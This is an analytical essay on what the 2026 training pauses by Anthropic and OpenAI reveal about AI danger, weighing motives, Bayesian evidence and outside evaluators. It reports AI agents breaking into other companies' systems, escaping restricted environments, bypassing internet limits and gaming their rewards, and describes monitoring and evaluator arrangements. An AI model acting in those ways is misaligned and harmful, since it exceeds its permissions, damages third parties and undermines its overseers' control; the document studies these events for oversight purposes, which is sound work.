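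The Hindustan Times argues that slower progress would barely affect Anthropic's revenue because its models are already good enough for most business customers, and that a pause might even help if open-source developers had to slow down too. This is plausible if all developers slow down together, because nobody would offer customers anything newer, but much less plausible if Anthropic pauses alone, because it earns most of its revenue from recent models.

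The details of a company's proposal are better evidence of its motives than the fact that it made one. A company seeking protection would favor large fixed costs, which small competitors can't afford, and thresholds that spare its own products. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That promise doesn't slow any competitor, but a company also gives up far less by keeping it than by pausing.

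People can support the same rule out of concern or self-interest. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays were supported both by churchgoers who objected to drinking and by smugglers who profited when the shops closed. An AI developer can have both motives at once. Regulatory capture can also lead to weaker rules as well as stricter ones. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly about companies securing weak rules or none at all.

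### Freeing computing capacity

Training models and serving customers use the same limited supply of chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was considering a slowdown in September just as it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra models had strained its capacity. Siddiqui quotes nobody who says that one event caused the other.

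A shortage of computing capacity lowers R, the revenue a developer gives up by pausing, because customers are already waiting to pay for the chips that a pause would free. A developer with only this motive would move the chips to paying customers, reopen subscriptions and resume training when new data centers came online. Limited capacity alone can explain a pause, but it doesn't explain an alarming announcement, because the developer would have no need to mention danger.

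OpenAI had already paused some training runs when it turned subscribers away. Either pausing them hadn't freed enough chips, or the company hadn't used the freed chips to serve customers. To test the explanation, outsiders would need OpenAI to disclose how it used its chips before and after the pause.

### Legal exposure after incidents

Avoiding lawsuits is another plausible motive for a pause. In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sacks said that if the industry's worst warnings came true, Anthropic could face the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits". He was describing what the company stood to lose, not accusing it of pausing to avoid lawsuits, and none of the prominent critics seems to have made that accusation.

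Expected damages are part of L, the private loss that a developer avoids by pausing. A developer that paused only to avoid damages would stop whatever had caused the incident and say little about it, because plaintiffs could use a public admission that it knew of a danger. The pause itself carries less legal risk, because Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from citing a safety measure adopted after an injury as proof of negligence. Securities law gives a company a reason to warn investors, but not to stop training.

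Unlike a shortage of chips, legal exposure is more likely if the models really are dangerous. Suppose fear of lawsuits is the only private reason for pausing, and it is strong enough to cause a pause in 40% of developers that see a danger and 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 developers, 140 that see a danger would pause, as would 80 that don't, so an observer who saw a pause would put the probability of danger at 64%. If the fear were equally common in both groups, at 40%, that probability would be only 30%. A pause prompted by lawyers can therefore still be evidence of danger, although observers who have already read about the incident should count only the additional evidence from the pause.

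### The timing of a share offering

A company about to sell shares cares especially about what investors believe on the day of the sale. If investors think dangerous technology must be powerful, a developer motivated only by the sale would raise the alarm shortly before the offering, promise as little as possible and resume full speed once it had the money. If danger frightens investors, the same developer would keep quiet until the sale was over.

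Nobody knows whether Amodei's call helps or hurts Anthropic's share sale. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's banks might lower its valuation or postpone the sale. Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor, predicted that the sale would go ahead because the market "knows how to price risk". Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, and it filed publicly six weeks after Amodei's call. This timing is consistent with Anthropic using the alarm to sell shares, but also with Anthropic being sincere and still needing money.

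Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026, because concern about safety made it an "ill-advised moment". According to HK01's *AI末日論*, he also said the company would rather give up its offering than threaten humanity's survival. Turning down a reward can make a good deed more convincing, as it did for the blood donors, but only if the reward was available. OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. If it had a 10% chance of being ready in 2026, a company that didn't care about safety would still not have listed 90% of the time. Even if a sincere company would always have postponed, not listing would be only about 1.1 times as likely from a sincere company as from an indifferent one (a likelihood ratio of 1.1).

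Burry sees the postponement as more evidence for his view, since it gives the companies more time and adds to the impression that their technology is extraordinary. But he also sees an approaching offering as a reason for hype. If his theory predicts alarm whether a company lists or waits, neither choice can support it. His claim that the companies are hiding weak growth is easier to check. It would be more convincing if sales growth had slowed before September, but a single quarter's revenue isn't enough to establish that.

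Burry isn't neutral either. In October, TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reported that he hoped a market crash would stop both companies' offerings. His accusation is also cheap talk, so people should judge it by evidence they can check.

### Telling the motives apart

The table shows what a developer would probably do if it had only one of these motives.

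| Action | Concern about danger | Advertising | Slowing rivals | Freeing chips | Avoiding lawsuits | Share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for everyone to slow down | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| Announces its own pause as a safety measure | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Stays paused for a year while rivals continue | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Gives the freed chips to safety research | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
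| Shows outsiders its evidence of danger | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |

Calls for a slowdown fit most of the explanations, so they do little to show which one is right. A long unilateral pause is the most informative action in the table, because a developer that paused to advertise its power would eventually lose its claim to the most powerful model, and one that paused to hold back its rivals would help them instead. But even a sincere developer might not pause for that long, so a short pause doesn't prove a selfish motive.

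A less costly action can also change what observers believe. Suppose m is 0.4, so a pause raises belief in danger from 20% to 30%. Observers then learn that the developer has given the freed chips to safety research. If 80% of developers that paused over a danger would do this, but only 20% of those that paused purely for private reasons, belief in danger rises to 58%.

Observers can also look at what ends the pause. A developer that was short of chips will resume when it has more, and one that wanted favorable rules will resume when it gets them. A developer that paused because of a danger should be able to explain what has changed to make training safe, and to demonstrate the change to someone who can check it.

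## From the developer's belief to the actual danger

Suppose observers have ruled out every ulterior reason for a pause and are certain that the developer stopped because it believed there was a danger. They still don't know whether that belief is correct or what the danger is.

The usual signaling models leave out the gap between belief and fact because they assume that the sender knows the truth. Spence's workers know how productive they are, so an employer who learns what a worker believes also learns the fact. An AI developer, however, has to interpret test results and can misread them. A costly pause can separate developers that believe in a danger from those that don't, because the two groups expect to gain different amounts by pausing. But developers that are right and developers that are equally sure but mistaken expect the same gain, so they will accept the same losses and the pause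 can't distinguish them.

### How much a sincere alarm is worth

Observers therefore need to know how reliably the developer recognizes danger. Suppose it becomes alarmed with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, and pauses only if alarmed. Observers initially put the probability of danger at 20%. In 1,000 cases, the danger is real in 200, and the developer is alarmed in 120 of them. It is also alarmed in 80 of the other 800, which makes 200 alarms in total. A pause therefore raises the observers' estimate to 120/200, or 60%. A more expensive pause would raise it no further, because observers are already sure that the alarm is sincere. A more nervous developer might become alarmed with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. Its pause would raise the estimate only to 27%, even if it cost just as much.

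This example treats alarm as all or nothing. If developers can be more or less worried, a larger sacrifice shows greater confidence that the danger is real. Suppose a pause would save the developer $50 billion if the danger is real. It will give up $5 billion if it puts the danger at 10% or more, but $25 billion only if it puts the danger at 50% or more. Observers can treat these percentages as the actual chance of danger only if the developer is well calibrated, meaning that the dangers it rates at 50% turn out to be real about half the time. An overconfident developer would make the same sacrifice on weaker evidence.

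Rivals also can't tell from the cost of a pause what kind of danger the developer has found. It might be a fault in one of the developer's own training runs, or a problem that affects every sufficiently capable model. The developer might pause for as long in either case, but its rivals have a reason to stop only if the problem affects their models too.

### When rivals continue

Now suppose there are five developers that are equally good at recognizing danger and judge independently. One pauses and four continue. If any alarmed developer would pause, the four are not alarmed. A developer stays calm with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it isn't, so each one that continues multiplies the odds of danger by 0.4/0.9. The prior odds are 1 to 4, which gives

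(1/4) × 6 × (0.4/0.9)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.059

or a probability of about 5.5%. Observers should then be less worried than they were before anyone paused.

If the four would have continued regardless of what they knew, the fact that they continued is not evidence either way, and belief stays at 60%. The table shows some cases in between.

| Chance that an alarmed rival would pause | Belief in danger after one pause and four continuations |
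|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 5.5% |

A lone pause raises belief in the danger above the original 20% only if an alarmed rival had less than about a two-thirds chance of pausing too. Two people who agree that the pause was sincere and on how reliable developers are can therefore still draw opposite conclusions from it if they disagree about how likely an alarmed rival was to pause.

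There is some evidence that alarmed rivals would rarely pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The signatories had a reason to stress this, since they were asking for government action and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. But their claim fits the earlier examples in which a developer that knows of a danger still loses money by pausing. A company that makes this claim can't also cite its continued training as evidence that there is no danger.

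Rivals may also be calm because their models are less advanced. If the danger appears only in the leader's newest model, each rival might have a 10% chance of becoming alarmed whether or not the danger is real. Belief would then stay at 60% even if every alarmed rival would pause. The four rivals might also all rely on one test. Their calm would then count as one observation instead of four, and belief would fall only to 40%. For the same reason, three pauses based on the same flawed test are hardly better evidence than one.

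### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that pauses alone may be the one that has overestimated the danger most. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a general version of this problem. Several people who want only the common good can each take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's value with an independent error, and the step goes ahead if even one of them favors it. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly favoring the step, and with five people, the chance that at least one does is 58%.

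The auction version is better known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

In the five-developer example, each developer has a 10% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. Someone who hears only that at least one of the five is alarmed should therefore raise their belief from 20% to 38%. The 60% figure is correct if the observer was already watching the developer in question, or if only one of the five would ever pause.

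The analogy between a pause and the curse fails in several ways. In the model of the curse, one person's action decides for everyone, but a developer that pauses stops only its own work. The model better fits the decision to continue, because a single developer that underestimates the danger can build the dangerous AI system. A joint pause that needs every developer is a case of what Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling, where the least worried participant can prevent the pause. The table compares three rules the five developers could adopt for a joint pause.

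| All five pause if | Chance of a pause if the danger is real | Chance of a pause if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is alarmed | 99% | 41% |
| At least three are alarmed | 68% | 0.9% |
| All five are alarmed | 8% | 0.001% |

The people in the model also have equally good information and no money at stake, so their disagreement is meaningful. A rival that continues development may have less information than the leader, or may be protecting its profits. The curse is also most harmful when a step is irreversible, and a pause can end.

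Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, hold a vote, or allow for the likelihood that whoever acts alone has misjudged. Their example of a successful joint decision is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists adopted in 1974, which lasted until attendees at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines. In the comments on *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, one reader proposed something similar for AI, which would reveal alarm that competition otherwise hides. Each chief executive could privately register a willingness to discuss a pause, and the system would connect any two or more who did.

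A rule against acting alone would also have silenced some people who were right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably opposed it, but reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. Either way, observers should ask what a lone developer's rivals know, and what they would lose by agreeing, before dismissing its alarm.

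### The dispute over an unexplained pause

In the LessWrong story, governments respond within days to the imaginary Anthropic's unexplained pause, and readers disagreed about whether real ones would.

Supporters of a unilateral pause don't have to claim that it would prove the danger. The story's author conceded that the real Anthropic probably wouldn't pause this way and that some of the reactions were too fast. The author mainly argued against critics who assume that less careful developers would simply move ahead and a lone pause would achieve nothing. A pause would oblige the other companies to explain why they could do safely what Anthropic could not. It could also prompt an investigation. Suppose officials investigate once they put the chance of danger above 25%, but restrict all developers only above 75%. A pause that raised their estimate to 60% would lead to an investigation, which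 might find the evidence needed for restrictions.

The opposing argument is that a pause would show that the developer is sincere, not that the danger is real. According to one commenter, safety would come from convincing other developers that there is something to fear, not from "Anthropic signaling its moral seriousness". People who already think Anthropic is sincere but mistaken would learn nothing from more proof of its sincerity. The commenter compared a pause to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, which the board explained only with the vague statement that he had not been consistently candid. Few people with influence believed the board, and he returned within days. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would need to develop compelling evidence if its models turned out to be very dangerous. If it paused without showing any, people might conclude that it had none, just as buyers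 assume the worst about a heater without a test report.

That inference is weaker if publishing the evidence would be dangerous. A demonstration that a model can break into banks could help criminals do the same, and an account of how a model acquired a dangerous ability could show rivals how to reproduce it. The unilateralist's curse applies more closely to publishing such evidence than to pausing, because one leak makes the evidence public and nobody can undo it. In Bostrom and colleagues' first example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference. A developer may therefore have a good reason to withhold its evidence, but a developer with no evidence can give the same reason.

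In the comments, Thomas Kwa described how Anthropic might pause more convincingly. He supposes that the company has had three independent reasons to think its models are safe: they can't cause a catastrophe, they don't have dangerous goals, and people can monitor and control them. The company would have to show that at least two of these no longer held and that it had tried everything it could to restore them. It would then have the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the evidence before presenting it to rival developers and Congress. The company's leaders would announce a specific policy proposal along with the pause.

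Kwa's plan is slower, and in his scenario the company uses half of a two-month lead trying to fix the problem. But rivals learn what the danger is and have grounds to judge whether it is real. An unexplained pause might be enough to start an investigation, but it is much less likely to justify binding rules for companies whose own experts see no danger, because those experts would have nothing to examine.

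Events so far don't settle the dispute. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Anthropic had both held back a product and described a specific danger, so we can't tell from the reaction which of the two mattered more.

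### How evaluators can pass on evidence

An outside evaluator can examine evidence that a developer can't publish and report what it supports. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without sharing everything behind them. He points out that inspectors already check chemical factories for weapons production while protecting trade secrets. Brundage wants developers to be able to show that their systems are harmless, but the same method could show that a system is dangerous. Anthropic gives a similar justification in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will see it and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead.

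Suppose an evaluator confirms a danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it isn't. A confirmation raises belief in the danger from 60% to 92%. Even if four unalarmed rivals had lowered that belief to 5.5%, a confirmation would raise it to 32%. These figures assume that the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. An evaluator that sees only the tests the developer has selected will tend to repeat the developer's mistakes, so its confirmation will add little evidence.

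An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. If a developer could secretly consult three such evaluators and release only a report that agreed with its own view, it would get such a report 27% of the time even when there was no danger. A confirmation would then raise belief in the danger from 60% to 85% instead of 92%.

In October 2026, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators have often had much less. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models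 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. They also note that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Evaluators who have disagreed with a developer are more convincing when they later agree with it. In a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR judged that the company's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. In May 2026, METR judged that a section of a later Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence (METR, 2026).

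Evaluators with good access can still reach the wrong conclusion. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. An evaluator may therefore be able to confirm that a model misbehaved in a test but not how dangerous it would be elsewhere.

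### What developers had agreed to by late 2026

Amodei and Altman promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Each company then negotiated its own terms, and by the end of November these differed considerably.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the original promise. Reuters reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in its lowest tier need the company's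 approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines their tasks, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the conditions.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
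| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
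| Goodfire | OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

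Some of OpenAI's terms do protect evaluators. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential. That right lets readers distinguish an evaluator that looked for a danger and found nothing from one that couldn't look.

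Money can compromise evaluators too. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with. If Anthropic gave a danger as its reason for pausing and Accenture confirmed that danger, observers would have to ask whether Accenture would have been as willing to contradict its client.

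These agreements would help observers to different degrees if a developer paused. METR could report whether Anthropic's evidence supported its fears, and Anthropic could remove only narrow details. METR could also report this about OpenAI's evidence if the danger had appeared in the training run it was examining, but Transluce couldn't publish results about an unreleased OpenAI model. A developer would be most likely to find a reason to stop training in an unreleased model.

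## What the developers' pauses of 2026 revealed

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it publicly until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET interpreted the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited (an installment cost). But few people knew about the delay until it was over, and Anthropic had barely begun to sell anything in 2022. A young company that saw no danger might also have waited until it was ready to serve customers.

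The pauses of 2026 were more visible and involved far more valuable models. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which developers' AI agents entered, or tried to enter, computer systems without permission.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Open-ended | April, at the time |
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | August 18 |
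| Anthropic, summer | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | August 31, after most of it had resumed |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | The start by September 26, the end on October 23 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Open-ended | September 28 |
| Anthropic, winter | Initial training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | November 30 |

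What a pause reveals depends on what the developer gave up, whether outsiders could check it, what the public already knew, what evidence the developer offered, and whether a developer that saw no danger would have done the same.

### Withholding Mythos

According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said in April that it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. It gave access to selected partners and gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone else. The sacrifice shrank as Anthropic found ways to sell similar technology. By August, ordinary customers could use Claude Fable 5, a newer model with safeguards, while partners had access to Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards against hacking.

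Anyone could see that Mythos wasn't on sale. More importantly, software companies could check the security flaws it found in widely used programs, so observers didn't have to infer the danger from Anthropic's lost sales. Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He has an interest in saying so, but the companies could confirm the flaws without relying on his word. A developer that saw no danger in its model could have kept it scarce to make it seem powerful, but it would have had trouble finding such flaws to report.

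Anthropic took other costly steps that spring without announcing them, and described them on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, it discarded three days of Mythos's training after the model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practice) for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

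Because the public didn't know about these steps at the time, they are better evidence of real concern than an announced pause of the same size, but they don't prove it. Faulty training tasks also produce worse models, so a developer that cared only about quality would have fixed some of them. Anthropic also chose to publicize its earlier caution just after its models' misbehavior had embarrassed it. If a developer discloses only the episodes that make it look careful, observers get a biased sample.

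### The pauses of the summer

OpenAI restricted models internally before its best-known pause. In July, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company had stopped its staff from using a model designed to work for long periods, after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff had since regained limited access.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. Its rules, first published in 2023, therefore required it to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. The rules tied OpenAI's hands, at least loosely, because ignoring them would have damaged its reputation. But less than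 two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting them.

The broader slowdown OpenAI announced on August 18 covered less than many people assumed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. In its newsletter, OpenAI emphasized that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Altman wrote that the company would act unilaterally until the industry agreed on common standards, but a reader of *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* pointed out that OpenAI seemed to be pausing only some training and only for two weeks.

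OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't put a price on the pause. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably took between $4 million and $15 million of computing. At its annualized revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI brings in that much in less than three hours. The delay to its research probably cost much more. The new monitoring will also keep costing money now that training has resumed, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

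Outsiders couldn't check any of this. OpenAI's announcement describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so it was apparently over before the public heard of it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run ten days after the announcement, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI did publish some evidence. During one test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. In another, the company gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The maintainers could confirm the flaws, but the public had to rely on OpenAI for the comparison between the models.

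The pause revealed little, because the public already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Almost any developer would tighten its security after that, if only to avoid lawsuits. Suppose observers who know about the incident put the chance of a wider danger at 20%. If a developer that sees such a danger would pause 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would still pause 80% of the time, a pause raises their estimate to only 23%. OpenAI did act, and later cited the pause as an example of keeping its commitment to slow or stop development when necessary, but the incident would have made it hard to do nothing.

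Anthropic's response shows that a developer's remarks about its own restraint can mislead. The company told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Given the dates, that pause was probably still in progress, or had only just ended, when the company made the remark. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

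Anthropic had also stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them. Outsiders again learned about the pause too late to check it, although Anthropic planned to ask METR for an independent review of the incidents.

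The evidence Anthropic published was more informative than the pause. Its researchers trained a model on 80 faulty training tasks to find out whether such tasks could cause this sort of behavior. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several models Anthropic had already released, didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports Anthropic's theory that faulty tasks can cause such behavior, but it doesn't show that they caused the actual incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim they were the only cause.

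Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Like the safety engineer's reassuring reports, this admission is easier to believe because it goes against the speaker's interest. It is bad publicity for a company that sells itself on safety, and Anthropic had little to gain by inventing such a failure.

### An essay and one commitment

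In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He acknowledged that his earlier support for regulation had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

Most of the essay was cheap talk in the technical sense. It proposed that democratic governments and the industry pace AI together and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic could do neither alone, so it gave up nothing by proposing them. Anthropic also committed to inviting in outside evaluators, which it could do on its own. The essay didn't announce a pause in Anthropic's own training.

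That commitment soon produced evidence that an essay could not. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. The finding was awkward for a company that had just called for a slowdown, and outsiders could not have made it without access to the company's data and staff. It shows that the evaluators were free to report something unflattering, but not that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because the comparison covers many months before the essay.

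### OpenAI's halt in September

OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. After one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and then halted all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Wire reports differ on the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2. OpenAI's own report gives September 20, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The later date must be right, because OpenAI says training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

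The full halt may have lasted less than 11 days, because OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and later decided to stop the rest. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25. If the wider halt began then, it lasted about six days.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It alone decided when it was confident enough, and it did not disclose that it had restarted until October 23, 22 days later. During that time, people who believed that the halt was continuing gave OpenAI credit for a sacrifice it was no longer making. If observers need to see a long pause before they are convinced, they also need to know when it ends.

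OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved in the incident, although the training had already penalized the behavior. This is harder to dismiss because abandoning a model is a sunk cost, which a developer that saw no danger would have had less reason to accept. But the company didn't disclose how much work it had thrown away, and if the model was a small experiment, it gave up little by discarding it.

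During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems, and they succeeded. ANI quotes the company admitting that agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can verify that part of the account, though they can't yet verify OpenAI's repairs to its own systems in the same way. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. The company told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

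During this halt, OpenAI also stopped the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. OpenAI lost sales of an upgrade but could keep selling the earlier Astra. Outsiders could see that the new model wasn't available, but not whether OpenAI's staff were using it.

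A model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product. Business customers don't want an agent that acts without permission, and the developer may be liable for any damage it causes. OpenAI might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra out of self-interest alone. The decision is still evidence that the model misbehaved, since a developer with a well-behaved model would have wanted to sell it, but it is much weaker evidence that the model endangered people who would never use it.

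### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's most recent delay is different because no incident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computers that would better protect its models from theft.

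Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, the delay uses up about half of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic can still sell its existing models, though, and the pause in new releases costs more the longer it lasts. Outsiders don't know when training would otherwise have begun, but METR's staff inside the company could find out. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

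This delay could be more informative than the earlier ones because Anthropic had less reason to make it. Suppose that, without a recent incident, 30% of developers that see a danger would delay a model, compared with 10% of those that don't. A delay would then raise an observer's estimate of the danger from 20% to 43%, far more than would a pause that almost any developer would have made. The new computers complicate the comparison, since a developer waiting for equipment might also have delayed.

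But Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also quotes his view that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Someone who trusts him should conclude that he is worried about AI in general but hasn't seen anything that would make him stop, so the argument that a pause reveals a hidden danger would be wrong here.

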